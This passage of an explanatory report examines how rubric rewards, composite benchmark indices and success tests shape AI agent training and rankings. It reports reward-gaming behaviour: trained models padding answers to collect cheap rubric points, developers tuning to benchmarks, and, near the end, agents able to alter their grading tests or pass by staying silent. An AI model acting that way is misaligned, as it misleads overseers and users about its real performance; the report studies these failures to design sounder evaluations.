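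Heavier weights on the essentials would also have put these two agents in the right order. With 6 points for each essential, the terse agent scores 18/23 and the careless one 17/23. This works as long as each essential outweighs all the courtesies together. A rubric with 25 one-point minor criteria would therefore need essentials worth 26 points each, and few rubrics weight essentials that heavily.

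### Why an optimiser collects the cheapest points

In training, what counts is the average reward over many attempts. Let pᵢ be the probability that the agent meets criterion i, and W the total weight. Under a weighted sum, the extra reward per unit increase in pᵢ is

wᵢ / W

This rate is the same regardless of what else the agent does or how hard the criterion is. An eligibility check earns three times as much as a greeting. The check requires the agent to find the order, compare dates and apply the policy, while a language model can already greet people before this training. If the check is more than three times as hard to learn, the agent gains more reward per unit of training effort from courtesies.

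If criterion i belongs to an all-must-hold group with total weight W_g, and the agent meets the criteria independently of one another, the rate becomes

(W_g / W) × the product of the probabilities of the other criteria in the group

Suppose the agent checks identity and records its decision 90 percent of the time, checks eligibility 30 percent of the time, and performs each courtesy half the time. Grouping raises the rate for the eligibility check from 0.21 to 0.52 and cuts the rate for a courtesy from 0.071 to 0.022. The eligibility check's rate was 3 times a courtesy's before grouping and is 23 times a courtesy's after it.

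Grouping can have the opposite effect for a weaker agent. If the agent meets each essential criterion only one time in ten, the rate for the eligibility check is 0.006, which is about a thirtieth of its rate under the sum and less than the rate for a courtesy.

### The ProRubric experiment

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tested this reasoning on medical advice. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on questions and rubrics from the public dataset RubricHub, with about 20 to 30 criteria per rubric. The model wrote eight answers to each question, a judge model checked them against the rubric, and Group Relative Policy Optimization reinforced the better ones. Training ran for 300 steps, and the researchers repeated it with three random seeds.

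The researchers measured the results in two ways. *Rubric coverage* is the score on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations, which resemble the training rubrics. *Appropriateness* is the score on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria. Practising clinicians wrote these criteria, and the researchers kept them out of training. They test whether an answer makes the right decision for the particular user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text. A different judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both measures.

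Training the 4-billion-parameter model on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Much of this drop came early. In repeat runs that saved the model along the way, appropriateness had fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 steps. After training, the model wrote about four times as much. It answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. Two judge models that were given no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, in 66 and 94 percent of the pairs on which they reached a clear verdict.

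The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each checklist into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation. It rewrites each group as a paragraph that ends by naming a failure, such as delaying urgent care. The judge then gives one verdict per group, awarding the group's combined weight only if every criterion is met and the named failure does not occur. With this reward, coverage reached 35.0 and appropriateness 36.8, which recovers only 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost.

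One of the paper's examples, in which a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, helps explain the shortfall. ProRubric turns the 32 criteria into four groups, which are recognising the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). The score is still a sum across groups, so an answer that does everything else but never tells the user to seek urgent care earns 174 of 233 points, or 75 percent.

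### Which changes brought appropriateness back

The researchers also trained the smaller model on variants of both rewards. Each row for a trained model averages three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
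| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria word for word, in all-must-hold groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |

Answer length, the most obvious explanation, does not seem to fully account for the appropriateness scores. Halving the length limit made answers 42 percent shorter and barely changed appropriateness, but those answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. ProRubric with partial credit provides better evidence, because its answers were nearly as long as those from the weighted sum but scored 10 points higher.

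The choice of judge affected the size of the fall in appropriateness more than its direction. GPT-5.6-luna, from another model family, ranked eleven of the models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell only from 78.0 to 69.8, so a developer who relied on that judge would have underestimated the fall.

A KL penalty penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour. A strong penalty restored most of the appropriateness under the weighted sum, but mainly by preventing the model from learning much. At a quarter of that strength, the weighted sum reached 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage, while ProRubric reached 48.0 and 30.5, a better compromise than either reward achieved without a penalty. ProRubric's lead met the target set in advance for the weakest penalty but missed the one for the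 strongest, where it was 4.3 points instead of the required 5.

Tripling the weight of critical criteria did not help, but this was a mild test, because meeting three ordinary criteria can still make up for failing a critical one that started with the same weight as each of them. The experiment did not test what happens when each critical criterion outweighs all the ordinary ones combined.

Putting the unchanged criteria into groups where all must hold recovered about a third of the loss, which is strong evidence that how criteria are combined matters. It is weaker evidence for strictness, because partial credit and asking the judge for one overall mark both did as well as strict grouping. The researchers do not claim that requiring all criteria in a group to hold is the better choice. In all the successful variants, no criterion earns points on its own.

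A test on the untrained model's answers supports the same conclusion. The researchers edited answers to 300 cases and recorded how each reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points under the weighted sum but lowered it by 0.3 when the same criteria were grouped. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points under the sum and 0.8 in groups, less than the 1.1-point change a harmless paraphrase made to either score. Grouping therefore removed the reward for padding but still barely penalised the serious omission, probably because many answers were already failing the group that contained the recommendation. ProRubric, with its failure clauses, raised the penalty for the omission to 2.2 points.

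The combining rule is not the only thing that matters. Adding one fixed criterion, for answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the user, raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. The researchers leave it out of their method because it rewards almost the same thing as the held-out criteria. Ordinary supervised training on example answers from the same dataset did better still, reaching 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric, though it lowered the score on a medical exam by 5.7 points. Each example was the best of six by rubric score, so light selection on a rubric did no visible harm here, while 300 steps of reinforcement learning did. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with reward models.

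The pattern also varied by subject. On a broader appropriateness measure, training on a weighted sum lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. On a benchmark of research questions, where a good answer covers many points, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric scored 61.1. Letting one criterion make up for another does little harm when the criteria are interchangeable. For example, a reader may be no worse off if a literature review misses one method but includes another.

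All these results come from model judges scoring single answers, not agent trajectories. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard measure), but the gap was wider for complex responses. A refund agent also takes actions. A program can check some of its steps, which may leave less room for padding, but a mistaken payment can be harder to undo than a wordy answer. We don't yet know how large the effect is in agents.

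### Constraints, priorities and separate scales

An automatic fail, such as one for an unauthorised refund, is a hard constraint. It differs from a large penalty because no number of other points can offset it.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RLR3, a method built for questions about images that combines hard constraints with a gate. Its rubrics label each criterion essential or additional. The reward starts as a weighted sum, but it falls to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. The paper calls this hierarchical aggregation, because additional criteria count only if the essential ones are sufficiently met. Repetition loops and mixed languages also reduce the reward to zero.

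Using RLR3 instead of training on final answers alone raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score over 15 benchmarks with each of three training sets, from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. RLR3 also changed the criteria and how the grader checks them, so these results don't show how much the gate contributed.

RLR3 also rescales each criterion separately before adding. Raw scores are often close together. A transcription with one mistake and another with ten may both score above 0.9 for similarity, so the criterion barely affects the ranking. Yu and colleagues therefore spread out the scores within each group of attempts. If three attempts score 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98, all above the pass threshold, their scores become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If every attempt fails, the rescaled scores stay at or below 0.5, so the best failed attempt cannot get full credit.

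However, stretching can make the gate penalize high scores. Under the published formulas, a response that scores 0.92 on two essential criteria, but is the weakest in its group on both, has each score lowered to 0.5. The gate treats these as two partial failures and cuts the whole reward to zero.

Unequal scales also distort rubrics whose weights look fair. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that return a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. A criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by its gain, the gap between the judge's average scores for responses that meet the criterion and for those that don't. If the gain is 0.9 for a greeting criterion and 0.3 for an eligibility check, the greeting with weight 1 has as much influence as the eligibility check with weight 3.

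Equalising the gains made the rankings less accurate. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 percent on another, partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion. Fan and colleagues got better results by capping how much any one criterion could contribute. But they define the correct ranking by the number of criteria met, so a perfect result on their test would still put the careless agent, which meets seven of eight, ahead of the terse one, which meets three. Separate scaling makes a sum more accurate but still lets success on some criteria compensate for failure on others.

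*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) proposes a rule intermediate in strictness between a sum and a strict group. It arranges the criteria in a dependency graph and adjusts each criterion's score based on the criteria it depends on. The shop could use such a graph to give little credit for recording a decision that the agent reached without checking eligibility, while still giving full credit for the greeting. Someone who knows the task has to work out the dependencies.

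A lexicographic order sets priorities more firmly. It compares agents on the most important measure and uses the next only to break ties. The shop could compare the number of essentials each agent meets and consider courtesies only when those numbers are equal. The terse agent would then rank above the careless one because it meets three essentials and the careless one meets two. Unlike a gate, this rule also distinguishes an agent that meets two essentials from one that meets none.

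*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) approximates such an order for search agents with a single number. The reward is the final answer's accuracy, from 0 to 1, plus a bonus of at most 0.25 for finding useful material along the way. A fully correct answer therefore always outranks a completely wrong one. The bonus can reverse the ranking when accuracy differs by less than 0.25. For example, an answer scoring 0.5 with the full bonus beats one scoring 0.7 with none.

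None of these scores fully protects the essentials when averaged over many conversations. Under the gate, an agent that always meets the essentials but offers no courtesies averages 0.64, while one that offers every courtesy but fails an essential in one conversation in ten averages 0.90. If the shop can't accept a 10 percent failure rate, it has to set a limit on the rate and check it separately.

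### What strict rules cost

Suppose a task has five independent criteria and an agent meets each half the time. It meets all five in only 1 run out of 32. With eight attempts per task, as in the ProRubric experiment, all eight would fail under an all-or-nothing score about 78 percent of the time, and the training algorithm learns nothing from a group with identical scores. If the criteria were summed instead, all eight attempts would almost never get the same score.

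In practice, an agent that meets one criterion often meets others too, so complete success is more common than this calculation suggests. The problem also shrinks as the agent improves. At 90 percent on each criterion, all five hold in 59 percent of runs, and nearly every group of eight runs contains both passes and failures. But the training signal can still be weak. When ProRubric merged all its criteria into a single group, between 63 and 66 percent of the sets of eight answers received identical rewards. Coverage ended at 33.5 instead of 35.0, although appropriateness did not get worse.

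A developer might therefore start with a sum and switch to a strict rule once the agent succeeds often enough. The medical results suggest this is risky, because the weighted sum did much of its damage in the first 50 steps. Partial credit within groups looks safer. A small bonus can also help. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, it gave the algorithm something to learn from when every attempt at a question had the same outcome.

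Strict rules also make the grader's mistakes more serious, because one wrong verdict can cancel the credit for a whole group of criteria. Yu and colleagues' judge model judged 95.0 percent of individual criteria correctly but only 87.3 percent of whole responses, which had about three criteria each.

The closest evidence for agents is *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents on 2,353 simulated tasks with tools. Its reward covers tool choice, tool inputs, response safety, and helpfulness. An agent that breaks a strict criterion gets a penalty score for that whole dimension, but the reward is still a weighted average of the dimensions. With Qwen3-8B, the average risk score on four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7 to 15.9 percent, but accuracy on a test of ordinary tool use also fell, from 83.7 to 79.5 percent.

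A simpler reward, which multiplied a few yes-or-no checks so that all of them had to hold, reached 24.2 on risk and 80.8 on tool use. With another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the agent trained on the multiplied reward collapsed and scored zero on the tool-use test, while the agent trained on the RUBAS reward did not collapse. The two rewards used different criteria as well as different rules, so this does not prove that strictness caused the failure. It does show that a mostly additive reward can work well for agents when its criteria fit the task.

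### Whether one number can be enough

Every rule so far produces a single number, or scalar, because the training algorithms need one. In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising a reward is sufficient to account for intelligence and could lead to artificial general intelligence. In passages quoted in a reply, "Scalar reward is not enough" (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), Silver and colleagues say that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and they regard methods with several separate objectives as solutions to special cases.

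Vamplew and colleagues argue that methods for lists of rewards are more general than methods for scalar rewards, because a scalar is a list with one entry. They also point out that weighted sums can never select certain compromises. Suppose three agents score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and accuracy. With any nonnegative weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme agents gets at least 5 and the balanced one gets 4, even if the user much prefers the balanced one.

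This is a good objection to weighted sums, but a different scalar can avoid it. If the shop scores each agent by the lower of its two results, the balanced agent wins by 4 to 0. Their claim that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order holds for quantities that vary continuously, but not for eight yes-or-no criteria, which allow only 256 possible results that anyone can number in any order. The difficulty returns when the agent's behaviour is probabilistic, because probabilities vary continuously. That is why the gate could not rule out a small rate of serious failures.

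Their practical arguments are stronger. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adjust quickly when priorities change, while an agent that has seen only the total lacks the information to do so. Separate values also let people examine which trade-off led to a bad decision. Even if some scalar would produce the right behaviour, the designers may be unable to specify it, especially on the first attempt. Vamplew and colleagues propose that a system learn a range of policies for different priorities. An overseer would then choose among them, review the results and adjust the choice.

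Under this proposal, someone still has to decide how much each objective counts in order to choose a policy. An engineer who uses a scalar reward fixes that trade-off before training, and the person responsible for refunds may never see it. Keeping the objectives separate lets that person look at what each policy achieves and then choose. A shop that has to train on one number can get part of this benefit by keeping the verdict on each criterion and reading the verdicts separately before it lets the agent issue refunds.

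## Averaging many tasks into one index

Before a shop can train or test a refund agent, it has to choose a language model to build on, and it will probably start with a published ranking. Many of these rankings come from an index, a composite score whose parts are whole benchmarks. Someone writing a rubric can base it on what one task requires, but someone building an index has to decide how much, for example, physics should count relative to spreadsheet work, even though readers' own work may involve neither.

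### A weighted average and a fitted scale

Artificial Analysis is an independent company that tests language models, and VentureBeat reports that developers and enterprise buyers watch its rankings closely. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, from November 2026, is a weighted average of nine evaluations. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the weights and scoring rules.

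| Category (25% each) | Evaluation | Weight | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Rubric checks, and comparisons with other models' work |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Share of objectives completed, or zero if the agent breaks a guardrail |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Meeting every criterion in the rubric |
| Coding | FrontierCode | 15% | Tests and a rubric, or zero after any failed blocking check |
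| | Terminal-Bench | 10% | Passing the task's tests |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Passing the task's tests |
| | CritPt | 10% | Correct solutions to research-level physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Correct recall (10%) and not making answers up (5%) |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Correct answers to hard questions |

As with *τ-bench*, a model can make up for failures on strictly scored tasks with points earned elsewhere in the index. AutomationBench-AA gives agents office work in simulated business software. An agent scores zero on a task if it violates a guardrail by breaking something it should have left alone. In September's version 4.3 of the index, which gave AutomationBench-AA the same 5 percent weight, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5 percent on the evaluation and 53 overall, according to Artificial Analysis. If Astra had violated a guardrail on all 657 tasks,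 it would have lost about 3.4 index points and still finished ahead of Muse Spark 1.3, which scored 48.

As in a rubric, each part's influence depends on its scale as well as its weight. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, as used in chess, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a number between 0 and 1. A 100-point Elo lead therefore adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that to 1.5 points, even though the weight in the table would still be 15 percent.

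The research organisation Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) differently. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks as inputs, and few models have taken all of them, so a plain average would compare models that sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, instead fits a statistical model that places models and benchmarks on one scale. In the version in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

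1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's capability (its ECI), D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is a slope that sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch estimates all three sets of numbers together from whatever results exist, then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to be included.

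Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Another model might also score 72 percent on ARC-AGI but only 39 percent on WeirdML, the score expected at an ECI of 140. A least-squares fit to these two scores gives it an ECI of about 148, much closer to 150 than to 140, because ARC-AGI's steeper slope gives it more weight in the fit. At 148, the model's expected WeirdML score is about 55 percent. The index would mislead a buyer whose work resembled WeirdML, because it doesn't show that the model scored 16 points below that expectation.

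### When the leader depends on the weights

Suppose model A scores 90 on a customer-service test and 40 on a science test, while model B scores 70 and 65. With equal weights, B leads by 67.5 to 65. If the customer-service test has a weight of 70 percent, A leads by 75 to 68.5. The models tie when that weight is 5/9, or about 56 percent. A shop that needs an agent only for refunds should put all the weight on the customer-service test, where A leads by 20 points, but an equally weighted index would rank B first.

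The ranking at the top of a real index can be just as sensitive to the weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, while Astra did better on Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench-AA. Modestly different weights on these tests could have put either model first. The index also leaves out cost, which averaged $7.63 per task for Claude Fable 5.1 and $3.26 for Astra, a difference that would decide the choice for many companies.

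Weights and tests also change between versions. Of the ten evaluations in version 4.0, from January 2026, none remains unchanged in version 5.0.1, and only four have successors from the same family. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that Claude Opus 5 had scored 63 on version 4.1.1. A month later the model scored 51 on version 4.3, because the company had introduced harder tests. Readers can use the scores to compare models within a version, but not to measure progress across versions. Epoch avoids these jumps by refitting its statistical model to old and new results together, though an AI model's ECI can then shift slightly even without new tests of that model.

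Another weakness of an index built from rankings is that adding a model can reverse the order of two others. Suppose A beats B on three tests out of five and B beats A on the other two. A has the better average rank, 1.4 against 1.6. Model C is then added, and it comes last on the three tests that A wins and second, ahead of A, on the other two. A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, although neither model's performance has changed and C never came first.

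The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule can rule out this kind of reversal without giving up something else. With three or more candidates, a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one overall ranking cannot meet all of these conditions:

- if every voter prefers A to B, the result puts A above B;
- the order of A and B depends only on how voters rank those two;
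- no single voter always decides the outcome.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes the theorem as a trade-off in which the designer can have only some of the desirable properties. For a benchmark, the tests are the voters and the models are the candidates.

Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt made this comparison in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024). They measured how much model rankings differ between a benchmark's tasks (diversity) and how far the overall ranking moves after changes that shouldn't affect it. Across seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, the more diverse ones were less stable. Arrow's theorem applies directly only to benchmarks that combine rankings. Averaging scores avoids it, but only by assuming that a point on one test is worth a fixed number of points on another. The 2,000 in the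 Elo conversion rests on the same assumption. Artificial Analysis also freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index, so models added later can't change it.

If all the tests ranked the models identically, they wouldn't conflict, but there would be little reason to run more than one. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) addresses the move from impossibility to possibility when a benchmark has several criteria. An index maker who adds unusual tasks to cover more kinds of work should expect a less settled ranking.

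### Which work the benchmarks contain

An index can only weight the tests that exist. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the American labour market. The study combined official figures on employment and pay with O\*NET, a US government database that describes the activities involved in 1,016 occupations. To save money, it used only a sample of 10,288 tasks, drawing small batches from each large benchmark until new batches added little coverage. A language model matched each sampled task to every relevant kind of work in two lists, one of occupational domains and one of skills. Two people checked 90 of the mappings and agreed with the model about 90 percent of the time.

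The benchmarks concentrate overwhelmingly on computer and mathematical work, mostly programming, which accounts for 7.6 percent of US employment. Some neglected fields are also done largely on computers:

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The pattern for skills is similar. Getting information and working with computers dominate the benchmarks but account for less than 5 percent of employment when Wang and colleagues weight each occupation by how much it relies on those skills. The benchmarks rarely test skills that involve dealing with other people, although most jobs need them, and so does a refund agent. The researchers attribute the imbalance to benchmark makers' preference for tasks that are easy to state and check.

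Together, the benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 job families in the domain list (56.5 percent). This is a generous count because a single matching task is enough for a family to count as covered. The number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor guide to how many domains it covers. GDPval covers 47.8 percent of the domains with 220 tasks, while WebShop, a shopping benchmark, covers 8.7 percent with 12,251.

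Because the benchmarks differ in size, an average over tasks weights them differently from an average over benchmarks. Three of the 43 benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) contain 68 percent of all the tasks, so they get 68 percent of the weight in an average over tasks but only 7 percent in an average over benchmarks. Either result could accurately be labeled "average performance on 43 agent benchmarks".

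Benchmarks don't necessarily need to mirror employment. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, better software engineering can speed up work in many other fields, so programming may deserve more than 7.6 percent. The number of tasks is also a crude measure of developers' effort, because a small benchmark can attract more attention than a large one. But a buyer in management or law can't assume that a high average on agent benchmarks is good evidence of performance in their field.

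### The case for a broad index

Despite these faults, a broad index is hard to replace because it gives everyone the same comparison, whereas each developer announces a model with its own table of results. For example, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* mentions that Google released Gemini 3 with a table of nineteen benchmarks on which it led. If two models are equally good, each will almost certainly beat the other on a few of nineteen tests, so either developer could publish a short table that is accurate and flattering by choosing those tests. Developers can't make that choice when an outside organisation fixes the tests and weights in advance.

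Averaging also reduces noise. With the weights in the Intelligence Index, independent errors of 3 points on every component would leave an error of about 1 point in the total. Errors that the components share, such as a judge model's preference for a certain style, don't cancel. The remaining noise can still matter near the top, where a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) notes that aggregate leaderboard scores contain "substantial measurement noise" of unknown size, and uses data on more than 4,000 models to trace its sources.

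Tuning a model to nine tests is harder than tuning it to one, but a popular index gives developers a reason to try. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would make its index overrate some models. It cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Artificial Analysis has been adding private test sets "to prevent gaming", and evaluations with private questions or answers made up 45 percent of version 4.3 of its index. This stops developers from training on the questions themselves, but they can still train on similar tasks. Such training makes scores misleading only if the improvement doesn't carry over to real work.

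Developers can also choose the highest-scoring model without training anything. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors above that variant's true value, which is another example of regressional Goodhart.

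### Whether models have a general ability

The strongest argument for a single number is that different benchmarks rank models similarly. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, as between benchmarks from the same category.

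Epoch also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component captured about half the variance and gave every benchmark listed a positive weight of similar size. Psychologists call such a pattern a general factor. Charles Spearman found one in 1904, when he saw that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Models scored high on a second, much weaker component if they were good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and maths. Epoch named this component "Claudiness" because four of the five models highest on it were versions of Claude Sonnet and the fifth was Claude Opus 4.

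Epoch offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch counts the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had invested in agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced maths.

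If the general factor is deep, a model with a higher index will probably handle the shop's refunds better, even if no developer has thought about refunds. If it is contingent, the shop can expect that benefit only if developers have trained on something like its task. The shop can't tell from the index whether they have trained on anything close to a 14-day refund window with its own exceptions.

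The correlation of 0.73 also overstates how well an index can help a buyer choose between current models. As Epoch points out, the data for some benchmarks cover many years, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019. But a buyer compares models of similar age and strength. Suppose each test score is the sum of general ability and an unrelated, test-specific part, and two tests correlate at 0.73 across all models. Among candidates whose general ability has a standard deviation one third as large, the correlation would be about 0.23. A broad index is therefore much better at ruling out weak models than at ranking the top five.

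### Choosing a model for one task

Changing an index's weights can make it more useful to a particular buyer. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* does this for several professions, using a list of work activities similar to O\*NET's. AutomationBench-AA counts for 5 percent of both the general and legal indexes, but 35 percent of the strategy and operations index, which includes support work. The refund shop would do better to start with that index than with the general one.

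Changing the weights can't make up for a missing test, however. The legal index contains no evaluation made only of legal work, although Artificial Analysis separately runs Harvey LAB-AA, in which agents produce legal documents. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a similar problem with cybersecurity. Epoch's general pool contained almost no cybersecurity tests, so it had to add 34 benchmarks to produce a separate cyber score. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

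Category scores help too, because they can differ widely within one model. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, whose index of 26.0 combines 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general knowledge, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A buyer who needs a model for office work and sees only the total would underrate this one.

The shop still needs to test models on its own conversations, but a small test is noisy. If two models each handle about 80 percent of refund requests correctly and the shop tries each on a separate set of 50 requests, the standard error of the difference between them is 8 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take 800 requests per model. It therefore makes sense for the shop to choose a shortlist using a broad or reweighted index, spend its testing budget on those few models, and use the index to break a near tie.

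Psychologists who study job performance had a similar debate for decades over whether to judge a worker by one composite score or by several separate measures. Supporters of the composite pointed out that an employer must choose between applicants and so needs an overall figure. Opponents replied that the parts of a job are often only weakly related. In that case, a sum of sales and punctuality describes no real trait, and two workers with the same total may have little in common.

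In 1971, Frank Schmidt and Leon Kaplan proposed that whether to combine measures depends on the purpose. A composite used for making decisions represents a worker's overall value to the employer, usually in economic terms. Its parts don't have to correlate, just as an accountant can add a company's rent and wages whether or not they correlate, but the weights have to reflect what each part is worth to that employer. The measures should stay separate when the purpose is to understand why someone performs well or badly.

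By this standard, the two AI indices depend on different assumptions. Epoch presents the ECI as a measure of an underlying capability, so it is valid only if the general factor is real. The Intelligence Index could be useful even if its nine evaluations were unrelated, but only to someone who would give coding and science a quarter of the total weight each. Few buyers would, so most should apply their own weights to the separate results.

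A developer trying to fix an agent needs to know how it fails, which an average can hide. A refund agent that forgets the purchase date halfway through a conversation needs a different repair from one that never looked it up, but both failures lower the average by the same amount. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) propose scoring an agent's trajectories on five separate properties, including how well it remembers earlier facts and whether it changes its plan after an error. They expect agents with equal success rates to have different profiles and to fail in different ways once deployed, but they have not yet tested this. They also note that a low score is often fine, since a program that writes one-off summaries has little use for long-term memory.

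## Success tests that do not match the task

An index averages thousands of verdicts on single tasks, and some of those verdicts are wrong even when no agent tries to game them. A test can pass work that did not do what the task required (a false pass) or fail work that did (a false failure). Suppose the shop tests its refund agent on the customer at day 35. If the test checks only that no money went out, an agent that crashed before replying gets a false pass. If it also requires the phrase "14 days" in the reply, an agent that wrote "two weeks" gets a false failure.

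A test can misjudge the outcome or ignore the procedure. For example, a shop's policy may require the agent to confirm a customer's identity before opening an order. An agent that skips this step but happens to be talking to the real customer leaves the same payment records as an agent that follows the policy. A test that checks only those records passes both, even though the agent that skips the step will eventually show a customer's order to someone else.

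### Credit for doing nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two conditions a sound benchmark must meet. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the test reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. The researchers turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which also covers how benchmark makers report their results. They applied it to ten popular open-source benchmarks, chosen to cover every type of ability in their survey. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

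Their best-known example is *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark that compares the final database with the correct one. In some tasks, the customer requests something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the same as the starting one. An agent that returns only empty messages therefore passes all of these tasks. It scored 38 percent on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35 percent. On the retail tasks, which include few impossible requests, it scored only 6 percent.

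The overestimate that Zhu and colleagues report is 38 percent only for an agent with no ability, because a competent agent that refuses for the right reasons deserves those marks. The 38 percent is more like the 25 percent that guessing earns on a four-option multiple-choice exam, and readers who don't know about it will mistake a weak agent for a mediocre one. The flaw can also hide breakdowns, since an agent that crashes in a tenth of its conversations loses no marks for crashes on impossible requests.

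The checklist turned up errors in both directions:

| Benchmark | Fault | Reported error |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | The agent can alter the tests that grade it | Up to 100% too high |
| *τ-bench* (airline) | A silent agent passes impossible requests | 38% too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | 31% too high |
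| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Loose text matching and a judge model that nobody had validated | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites changed after the tests were written | 28% too low |

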